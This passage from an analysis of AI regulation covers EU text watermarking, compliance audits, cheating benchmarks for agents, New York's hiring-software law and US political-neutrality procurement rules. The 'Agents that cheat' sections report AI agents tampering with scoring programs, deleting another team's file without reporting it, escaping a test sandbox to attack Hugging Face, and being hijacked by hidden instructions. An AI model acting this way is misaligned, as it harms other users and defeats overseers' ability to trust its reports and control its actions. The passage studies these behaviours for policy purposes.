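A fourth review is always possible, so "best extent possible" can't sensibly require a developer to keep reviewing as long as there are errors left to find. One review would be plenty for a system that recommends films, but a third may be worthwhile if errors could leave people without a job or a loan. The reference to the system's purpose helps a developer judge how many reviews are enough, but the developer still can't tell from it how many an inspector will expect.

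### How a text watermark works

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty to mark is firm, but the method has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. In judging feasibility, an authority must consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty doesn't apply when an AI system only helps with standard editing or leaves the meaning of a user's material largely unchanged.

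A picture file can carry a signed note about its origin. Plain text has no such place for a label, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified version works like this:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "grey" or "overcast".
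2. The software draws two candidates at random according to these probabilities.
3. It combines a secret key with the last few words of the text to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
4. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

The key favours "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others, so neither word appears more often overall. If one next word is almost certain, both draws will usually produce it, and the key then has no effect.

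To check a text, a detector recalculates the scores. In unmarked text, about half of the words score 1. Where the watermark had two different candidates to choose from, about three-quarters do, because a 0 gets through only if both candidates scored 0. The following figures assume, for simplicity, that the detector looks only at such open choices:

| Marked text | Expected number of 1s | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
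|---|---|---|
| 20 choices, unedited | 15 | about 2% |
| 200 choices, unedited | 150 | less than one in a trillion |
| 200 choices, half of them lost to editing | 125 | about one in 4,000 |

The evidence is therefore weak for short texts but can be very strong for longer ones. Editing weakens the mark because each replacement word has only an even chance of scoring 1 and changes the context the detector uses to score the next few words. A complete paraphrase leaves no more 1s than chance would produce. A better key wouldn't prevent this, because the mark consists of the original word choices, which the paraphrase has replaced.

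Whoever runs the detector has to choose a cut-off score, and faces the same trade-off as platforms that remove illegal posts. If a university flagged every text of this length that scored 125 or more, it would wrongly flag about 250 of every million texts without a watermark.

Anthropic describes similar limits to its watermark, which is sparse in factual passages and computer code, where often only one continuation is right. The mark can't show whether another company's model wrote the text. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's word choices for the mark to be detected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that text a person wrote can trigger the detector after Claude has worked on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote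 from text Claude heavily edited.

### The marking code and its critics

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary guide to the new duties on June 10, less than two months before they took effect on August 2. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to mark their output, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. The extra time came with a wider package of AI Act amendments that negotiators agreed in May. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) calls that deal the first real political acknowledgement that the original law had created major problems for companies implementing it.

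Anthropic and several other large developers signed the code in July, among about 190 signatories in all. In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide and that it would add the watermark to older models over the following months. It said the launch was worldwide because it had no durable technical way to limit the watermark to one region.

Mike Masnick, who had earlier argued that nobody can moderate content well at scale, criticises the watermarking requirement in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He argues that legislators were worried about deepfakes, a threat that in his view never really materialised, and that the burden will fall on people who use AI responsibly. A watermark shows only whether AI was involved, not how it was used. People hostile to any use of AI could therefore accuse someone of cheating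 for asking Claude to tidy up an article they had written themselves.

The law does little to reduce the risk of false accusations. The editing exception lets providers leave lightly edited text unmarked but doesn't stop them from marking it. Masnick notes that the code doesn't require marks on such text, and accepts that telling it apart from fully generated text could be complicated. Anthropic's decision to mark both is understandable, since a company may breach Article 50(2) by marking too little but not by marking too much. Germany's NetzDG gave platforms a similar reason to be overcautious.

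His claim that deepfakes aren't much of a problem is less convincing after the Grok scandal, though a watermark would hardly have helped there. The women and children in those images were harmed whether or not viewers knew the pictures were fake. Watermarks are more useful against deception, such as a forged news photograph, as long as the forger uses a service that applies them.

Masnick also suspects that Anthropic could limit the watermark to Europe, since websites routinely block visitors by country. But the AI Act covers foreign providers too if people use their systems' output in the EU. Checking a user's location wouldn't catch a brochure that a customer generates in Chicago and publishes in Paris.

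### Who decides what is feasible

The company makes the first decision by choosing a method. The code then influences what others expect of the company. Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for proving compliance, although signing it is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as Claude, and national authorities supervise most others. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a company can challenge them in court.

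The clause does take some power away from these officials. If Article 50(2) required a mark that survived all editing, an official could prove a violation by any provider with one paraphrased page. Under the actual wording, the official has to argue that a stronger mark was feasible, and competitors' products provide evidence on both sides. A large developer that marks no text will struggle to argue that marking is infeasible when Google has published a method and Anthropic has adopted it. But nobody can reasonably single out Anthropic for a mark that disappears in a full rewrite, since every rival's text watermark has much the same weakness.

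Officials still have a lot of discretion between those two extremes, because the law doesn't state how much editing a mark must survive. Suppose one company's watermark is detectable until users change 30% of the words, and a competitor's lasts until they change 50% but makes the service slower. An official could accept both or call the first one inadequate. A published test would narrow this choice. For example, it could require that a mark be detected in 95% of 500-word texts after a stated amount of editing, with a limit on false alarms. The rule would then have a threshold, as China's does, and companies could check their own products before an inspection.

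A state-of-the-art standard can also discourage progress. In the 1970s, Ford risked suffering for its apparent lead in cleaner engines. Today, a company that demonstrates a stronger watermark may raise the standard that it and everyone else must meet. With text, though, Google's publication has so far made compliance easier for a competitor.

Downloadable models are likely to produce the hardest disputes. The software that picks the words applies the watermark, so anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A lenient official could treat this as a limit of the technology, while a strict one could say the developer should have trained the watermark into the model or kept the model on its own servers. The strict reading would put nearly every developer of open models in breach and let the official choose which ones to penalize.

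The Garante's April 2023 order required OpenAI to correct a false statement about a person or, if that wasn't technically possible, erase the person's data. Officials could still dispute whether a correction was possible, but OpenAI could end the dispute by erasing the data. Article 50(2) has no such alternative for text whose watermark is too weak. Drafters could add one, such as letting a provider keep a searchable record of its output, but a record of everything people generate would create a privacy problem.

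## Compliance audits that every AI model fails

China's 90% pass mark for chatbots gave companies a number to check before launch. Researchers began trying to score models in a similar way against the EU's AI Act before it became law, and no model got full marks in either of two early attempts. The scores depended heavily on choices the law had left open, so these results don't mean the Act is impossible to meet.

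### How a duty becomes a score

An auditor picks a requirement, chooses a test to stand in for it (a proxy), and sets a passing score. For example, the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking each model 74 yes/no questions, some deliberately misleading, to which the right answer was always to deny being human.

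A model that answers 70 of the 74 questions correctly scores about 95%. The law doesn't state whether that is enough, and the score may not matter anyway. A company could comply by putting a permanent notice above the chat window, even if its model got half the questions wrong. Another company could break the rule every day by using a model with a perfect score to write to customers who never think to ask.

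### Two early audits of the AI Act

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers against the European Parliament's version of the Act in June 2023, a day after Parliament adopted it. The Stanford University team found 22 duties in the draft for makers of foundation models (general models on which other products are built). They chose the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information and gave each developer 0 to 4 points per duty, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed fairly well, and they resolved their differences with help from the rest of the team.

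BLOOM, an open model associated with the company Hugging Face, scored highest, with 36. Tech Brew (2023) reported scores of 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic scored 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha 5, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

Developers lost most of their points for not publishing information such as the copyright status of their training data, their energy use and their test results. None of the ten explained which risks they could not reduce and why, as the draft required. A company can fix most of these failures by documenting the missing information. Bommasani and colleagues added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42, which they considered good evidence that compliance was within reach.

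That is a little generous, because the two organisations released their models differently. Developers who publish a model openly tend to disclose its training well, but they find it harder to monitor how people use it. The 12 duties also exclude some of the most substantive of the 22, so the scores understate how hard it would have been to meet them all. Still, nothing in the results suggests that developers failed because they lacked the technology.

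The scores measure compliance with a draft that changed before it became law. EU negotiators reached political agreement only in December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

Stanford's later work moved from legal duties to transparency in general. The first edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index gave OpenAI and Anthropic low grades (Lazzaro, 2023). The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, so the other companies can hardly claim that a high score is impossible, though secrecy may be worth more to a company whose models are its main product.

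COMPL-AI, the source of the 74 questions, tested models instead of their makers' disclosures. Guldimann and colleagues, based mainly at ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI, derived technical requirements from the Act's general principles and matched them with existing benchmarks. For example, they tested resistance to cyberattacks with hand-written prompts designed to make a model break its instructions. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, converted each result to a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo.

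All 12 models got the same score on two requirements. They scored 0 on traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a gap Anthropic has since started to close by watermarking Claude's text. They scored 1 on protecting personal data because the available tests couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them, which doesn't show that they had memorised none. For requirements such as explaining a model's output, the team found no adequate test and gave no score.

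An average can also hide a low score in one area. Mistral-7B averaged 0.72 despite scoring only 0.40 on robustness and safety, because it scored 0.99 on privacy and 0.98 on social and environmental matters. A regulator who set the pass mark at 0.80 would have passed two of the 12 models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. At 0.75, seven would have passed.

### Why a failed test is not a breach

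*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey of such tests, says COMPL-AI showed that no model fully complied with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues describe their findings similarly in one passage, but they warn in a footnote that their tool is not an official audit and that its results should not be read as legally binding.

A low COMPL-AI score does not necessarily mean that a model violates the EU AI Act. COMPL-AI combined the duties for general-purpose models with those for high-risk systems, so a model could lose points on a duty that didn't apply to its maker. It also tested models without the filters, notices and human checks that a finished product would include. And the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems, not a perfect benchmark score.

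A low score also doesn't show what needs fixing. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) imagine software that automatically checks AI systems against the law and then fixes them. They point out that a single total like COMPL-AI's wouldn't be enough for this, because repairs depend on knowing which data set or component breaks which provision. Similarly, a company facing a fine can't know what would end the case if an official tells it only that it scored 0.74.

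Marino and Lane worry more about systems that wrongly pass than about those that wrongly fail, since a false pass leaves people exposed to harm. That priority is reasonable for a safety check, but a regulator who avoids false passes by making the test stricter will fail more compliant companies, and must then decide which of them to pursue.

### Agents that cheat

A newer set of scores shows how much an audit's result depends on the pass mark. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, cheat on ordinary work, including by tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage.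 It deleted a large file another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

A regulator would have good reason to care. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

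Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeated the runs, and averaged the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. Suppose a law limited that share. These are the results for nine of the models under three possible limits:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Zero tolerance | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | fails | passes | passes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | fails | passes | passes |
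| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | fails | passes | passes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | fails | passes | passes |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | fails | fails | passes |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | fails | fails | fails |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | fails | fails | fails |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | fails | fails | fails |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | fails | fails | fails |

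Under zero tolerance, an official could fine OpenAI for the model on the list that cheated least and ignore the one that cheated almost 80 times as often, even though both broke the rule. Under the 5% limit, the official would have no case against GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that failed could point to two competitors that had passed or, if it were singled out, to others with worse scores.

Models fare much the same in other tests if no failures are tolerated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated. In March 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page described a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions, and no model "came out clean".

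### Luck and the length of the test

A zero-tolerance rule also behaves oddly as a test, because the result depends on how long the examiner keeps going. Suppose an examiner runs each model 125 times, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of passing then depends on the model's true rate of cheating:

| True rate of cheating | Chance of passing with zero tolerance | Chance of passing with a 5% limit |
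|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 4% | 0.6% | 77% |
| 6% | 0.04% | 37% |

If the examiner ran the best of these models 1,000 times instead, the model's chance of passing with zero tolerance would fall from 37% to about 0.03%. An official who wanted to fail a company under a zero-tolerance rule could do so just by ordering a longer test.

The 5% limit also produces errors, failing the 4% model about a quarter of the time and passing the 6% model more than a third of the time. A longer test makes these errors rarer, so here extra runs help an honest company. Real runs are less informative than assumed in the table, because a model that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat again when the examiner repeats it. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, so its true rate could be on either side of the limit. A carefully written rule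 would specify whether the limit applies to the measured score or to one end of that range.

The average can also hide a serious fault, as it can in China's test. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% and pass, even if that one scenario involved deleting other people's files.

### Who sets the limit and who could game it

A company whose model scores 8.0% would be happy with a limit of 10%, while rivals whose models score 4.1% would prefer 5%. On these results, a 5% limit would exclude every Google model that Gray Swan tested for cheating. A government could have good reasons for choosing 5%, but if it sets the limit after seeing the scores, nobody can tell whether it did so for safety or to decide which companies would pass.

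The choice of test matters just as much. InternetUA reports that when Gray Swan made 15 different attempts to hijack each model with hidden instructions, it succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's model would pass a 5% limit on that test and Nvidia's would fail, even though the same limit on cheating shuts Google out.

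The number of attempts an audit counts can decide whether a model passes. According to the tracker, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 19% of the time. The model would then meet a 5% limit on the chance of a break if the limit applied to one attempt, but not if it applied to 15.

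An auditor measuring cheating must also choose whether to report it as a share of passes or of all runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes but only about 15% of all runs. A law that limited cheating to 20% would have to specify which rate it limits. One model didn't cheat at all under those instructions, but with only 23 tasks, a model that cheats 5% of the time has about a 31% chance of never cheating during the test.

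When Kouremetis's instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. A company could put such a warning in the version of its model that it submits for testing. This would be an easy safety measure if the company kept the warning in the product it sold, but it would be gaming the test if the company removed the warning afterwards.

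Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that deciding whether an agent cheated usually depends on human reviewers or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This removes much of the argument over individual cases, although an agent might still find a shortcut that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards agency, used software and human reviewers to look for cheating in old test records. It cautioned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Regulators shouldn't treat such a figure as proof of a violation, and a court might not either.

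Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This prevents the simplest form of gaming, but it also stops a company from checking its own product in advance or challenging a bad question. In August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described a possible way round this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). They aim to build trust in proprietary benchmarks by running them in cryptographically secure environments.

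The examiner's business interests matter too. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for stricter separation when outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with no other significant business between them and no payment that depends on the evaluators' findings. A legal pass mark would make these conditions more important, because a private tester's result could then keep a product off the market.

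Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. That fear is understandable, but if a company can withhold its bad results, outsiders can't compare it with other companies to tell whether an enforcer picked the worst offender.

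### A hiring law that employers could obey

Violations of New York City's law on hiring software were widespread and penalties were few, even though employers could meet its requirements, so this pattern does not by itself show that a rule is unmeetable. The city began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and plays a large part in the decision. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

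The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. The city's law sets no minimum for this ratio. An employer with a bad result can comply by publishing it, though the figure might then help an applicant who sues for discrimination under another law. The law requires a process rather than a particular result, and an employer that can afford the software can usually afford the audit.

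For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The title refers to the discretion the law gives employers, who largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in their decisions for the law to apply. An employer with no report on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such software or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common benchmark in discrimination cases, so employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

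The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. The city's hotline misdirected most of the auditors' test calls, and applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know an employer was using.

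If most of those possible violations were real, the department could have punished some of the companies and spared others. But an employer could end this risk by commissioning an audit and publishing the result, and its standing with the department would then no longer matter. No developer in Gray Swan's results could protect itself this way under a ban on all cheating.

### The Commission's first requests

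Under the AI Act, the European Commission has started by questioning companies rather than by using test scores. On September 1, 2026, it sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), published on a small specialist site. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models had taken effect a month earlier. Mills calls the requests the first enforcement actions under those powers, but a request for information doesn't accuse a company of a violation.

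Mills names none of the recipients, so we can't tell from the report whether the Commission began with the largest developers, the riskiest or the least cooperative. The survey seems broad from the number of recipients alone, since only a handful of companies make frontier models. Italy's privacy authority, by contrast, has acted against one chatbot at a time. Writing to everyone at once leaves less room for favouritism, and the answers could let the Commission compare companies, which outsiders usually can't do. The Commission will be selective later, when it decides which answers to pursue.

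A company can comply with a request like this by answering it fully and truthfully. The Act lets the Commission fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, so its first penalties could be for faulty paperwork, as some of Germany's were under its law on illegal posts. The requests may also cover duties that the Stanford team could not score in 2023 because too little information was public.

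## Political neutrality as a condition of US government purchase

The US government has demanded truth and political neutrality from AI companies as a customer, whereas the European Commission deals with them as a regulator. A company that dislikes the US terms can therefore give up the sale and keep serving everyone else. President Donald Trump set those terms on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

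The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

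Taken alone, the demand that models "shall be truthful" is as absolute as the accuracy rule that China proposed and dropped. But the order also required the White House budget office to write guidance that accounts for technical limitations and gives vendors some latitude. The guidance had to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). A developer that deliberately slanted its model could therefore satisfy this part of the order by disclosing the slant.

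### The administration's case

The order argues that people will increasingly learn from AI, and that ideology built into a model makes its answers less accurate. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures. This seems to be Gemini, whose ability to generate pictures of people Google suspended in early 2024 after complaints. The order also mentions a model that would celebrate the achievements of people of other races but not those of white people. Companies can fix faults like these, and a buyer has good reason to insist that they do.

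The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This distinction is fair, because an agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public should want it to treat voters of both parties alike, and no company has a right to the agency's money.

Some evidence also suggests that the complaint about slant isn't confined to Republicans. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors asked people to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, Democrats as well as Republicans. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. However, the study measured perceptions, and people can see a slant in an accurate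 answer.

The only dogma the order names is associated with the left, which makes the order less convincing as a neutral rule. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said it was aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). An official who shared that view might look hard for left-leaning slant and overlook right-leaning slant.

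### What vendors must disclose

The guidance came on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the budget office's director that is also known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". For every purchase of a language model, agencies must ask the vendor for:

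1. an acceptable use policy
2. a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
3. guides or other resources for users
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example when a chatbot will serve the public. This includes system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. Agencies can also ask what a developer changed to comply with any other government's rules. Anthropic might then have to explain the text watermark it adopted because of EU law. But where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

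The memo applied to new purchases immediately. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts before extending them, if not sooner. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement procedures and give their staff a way to report violations. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

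The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. Agencies need only check free open-source models before using them, and they have some discretion over models they build themselves and over image and voice tools.

A competent vendor can supply all of these documents, so at this level the memo sets a procedural requirement. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear how companies could comply with the order. After the memo came out, Axios found that the memo read more like the usual treatment of high-risk contracts, with the word "woke" appearing only in the order's title. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, described it mainly as a set of transparency requirements.

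Disclosure made the vague order workable as a paperwork requirement. But the documents are also meant to let the agency decide whether the model complies with the principles, and the memo gives no score or test for that decision. Two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

The vendor also bears much of the financial risk. The order directs agencies to write contracts that charge the vendor for taking the model out of service if the agency ends the contract over a violation, after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix it. The order doesn't cap this charge, so it could exceed what the vendor earned from the sale. The memo doesn't repeat this term, but it directs agencies to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,”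 White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination or legal exposure.

### The Energy Department's stricter clause

In May 2026, about two months after the memo's deadline, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions and a ready-made contract clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) treats the two principles quite differently.

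The duties on truth concern process, and a careful company can meet them. The contractor promises that it has used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. It must also document the system's weaknesses and make reasonable corrections if the government reports repeated errors.

The contractor "will ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint, unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. This requirement has no allowance for effort or technical limits, so a single slanted answer would breach it.

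Other parts of the clause are milder. One defines neutrality as not *systematically* favouring a party or viewpoint, and another requires repairs only for material instances of systematic bias. A fair-minded officer would read these provisions and the strict sentence together and ignore a stray answer. An officer who wanted to get rid of a vendor could rely on the strict sentence. The government would still have to reasonably determine that the failure is material, give written notice and allow time for a correction before it could withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or pursue termination. The clause doesn't mention decommissioning costs, although the order tells agencies to include them.

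The word "viewpoint" also puts the two principles in conflict. A truthful model will answer yes when asked whether human activity causes climate change, which disadvantages the opposing view. Most officials would presumably put truth first. But the parties disagree about which questions have settled answers, so an official who decides whether a question is settled is making a political judgment.

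The clause applies to all subcontractors, many of which resell or build on another company's model. A reseller can adjust the system prompt or add a filter, but it can't retrain the model, so fixing a violation may depend on a developer that has no contract with the department. Vought recognises this problem in his memo and tells agencies to take the vendor's role into account.

The department also limited the clause to purchases in which AI is a predominant part, so ordinary office software with a few AI features may be exempt. For now, the clause also excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

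### Why perfect neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model could satisfy a strict neutrality rule. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give two kinds of reason why it can't be achieved.

Some arguments that no AI system can be fully politically neutral are philosophical. An answer halfway between left and right is itself a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the case for neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know.

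The technical reasons are more familiar. Models learn from human-written text and human ratings, and both contain political leanings. Answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

The philosophical argument defeats an absolute duty of neutrality, but it matters less to a buyer who only wants a model that is clearly fairer than its rivals. Fisher and colleagues agree that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a political question, talk around it, present all reasonable views, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. A developer can make the system treat all users and topics alike, make it mirror each user's leanings, or publish its known biases. The eighth approach is to have many models with different slants, so that users can compare them.

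These methods conflict, since a model can't both give everyone the same answer and mirror each user. Each also has drawbacks. For example, presenting every view can make weak arguments look as good as strong ones. The order's disclosure option resembles the idea of publishing a model's biases, but Fisher and colleagues point out that a slanted model can still influence people who know about its slant.

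Researchers checked how four models handled political opinion questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling it in 8.1% of answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

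### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of the company's own models. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, a neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A charged conservative version claims that the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. Under the test, the model may match the user's tone, but its facts and reasoning should stay the same.

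Another model then scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

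No model scored zero on this test, and neither did the reference answers that OpenAI created as examples of objectivity. Those answers would therefore fail a rule that required a score of zero.

OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias, partly because few people ask about politics. That could still mean up to 10,000 biased answers in every 100 million. Each would be a breach under the Energy Department's strict sentence, but the department's references to systematic bias might cover none of them.

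Anthropic released a different test a month later, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as one essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test also records how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses:

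| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

An agency could use this table to justify buying quite different models. Gemini does best on even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 on opposing views and Grok on refusals. Llama has by far the worst score for even-handedness, yet it acknowledges opposing views more often than Gemini.

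The top four even-handedness scores are also too close together for a pass mark to separate them reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and when Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, the two agreed on 92% of pairs. At that rate they would disagree on 108 of the 1,350 pairs, whereas the gap between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only about 40 pairs. Human graders agreed with one another even less often, on 85% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the model graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

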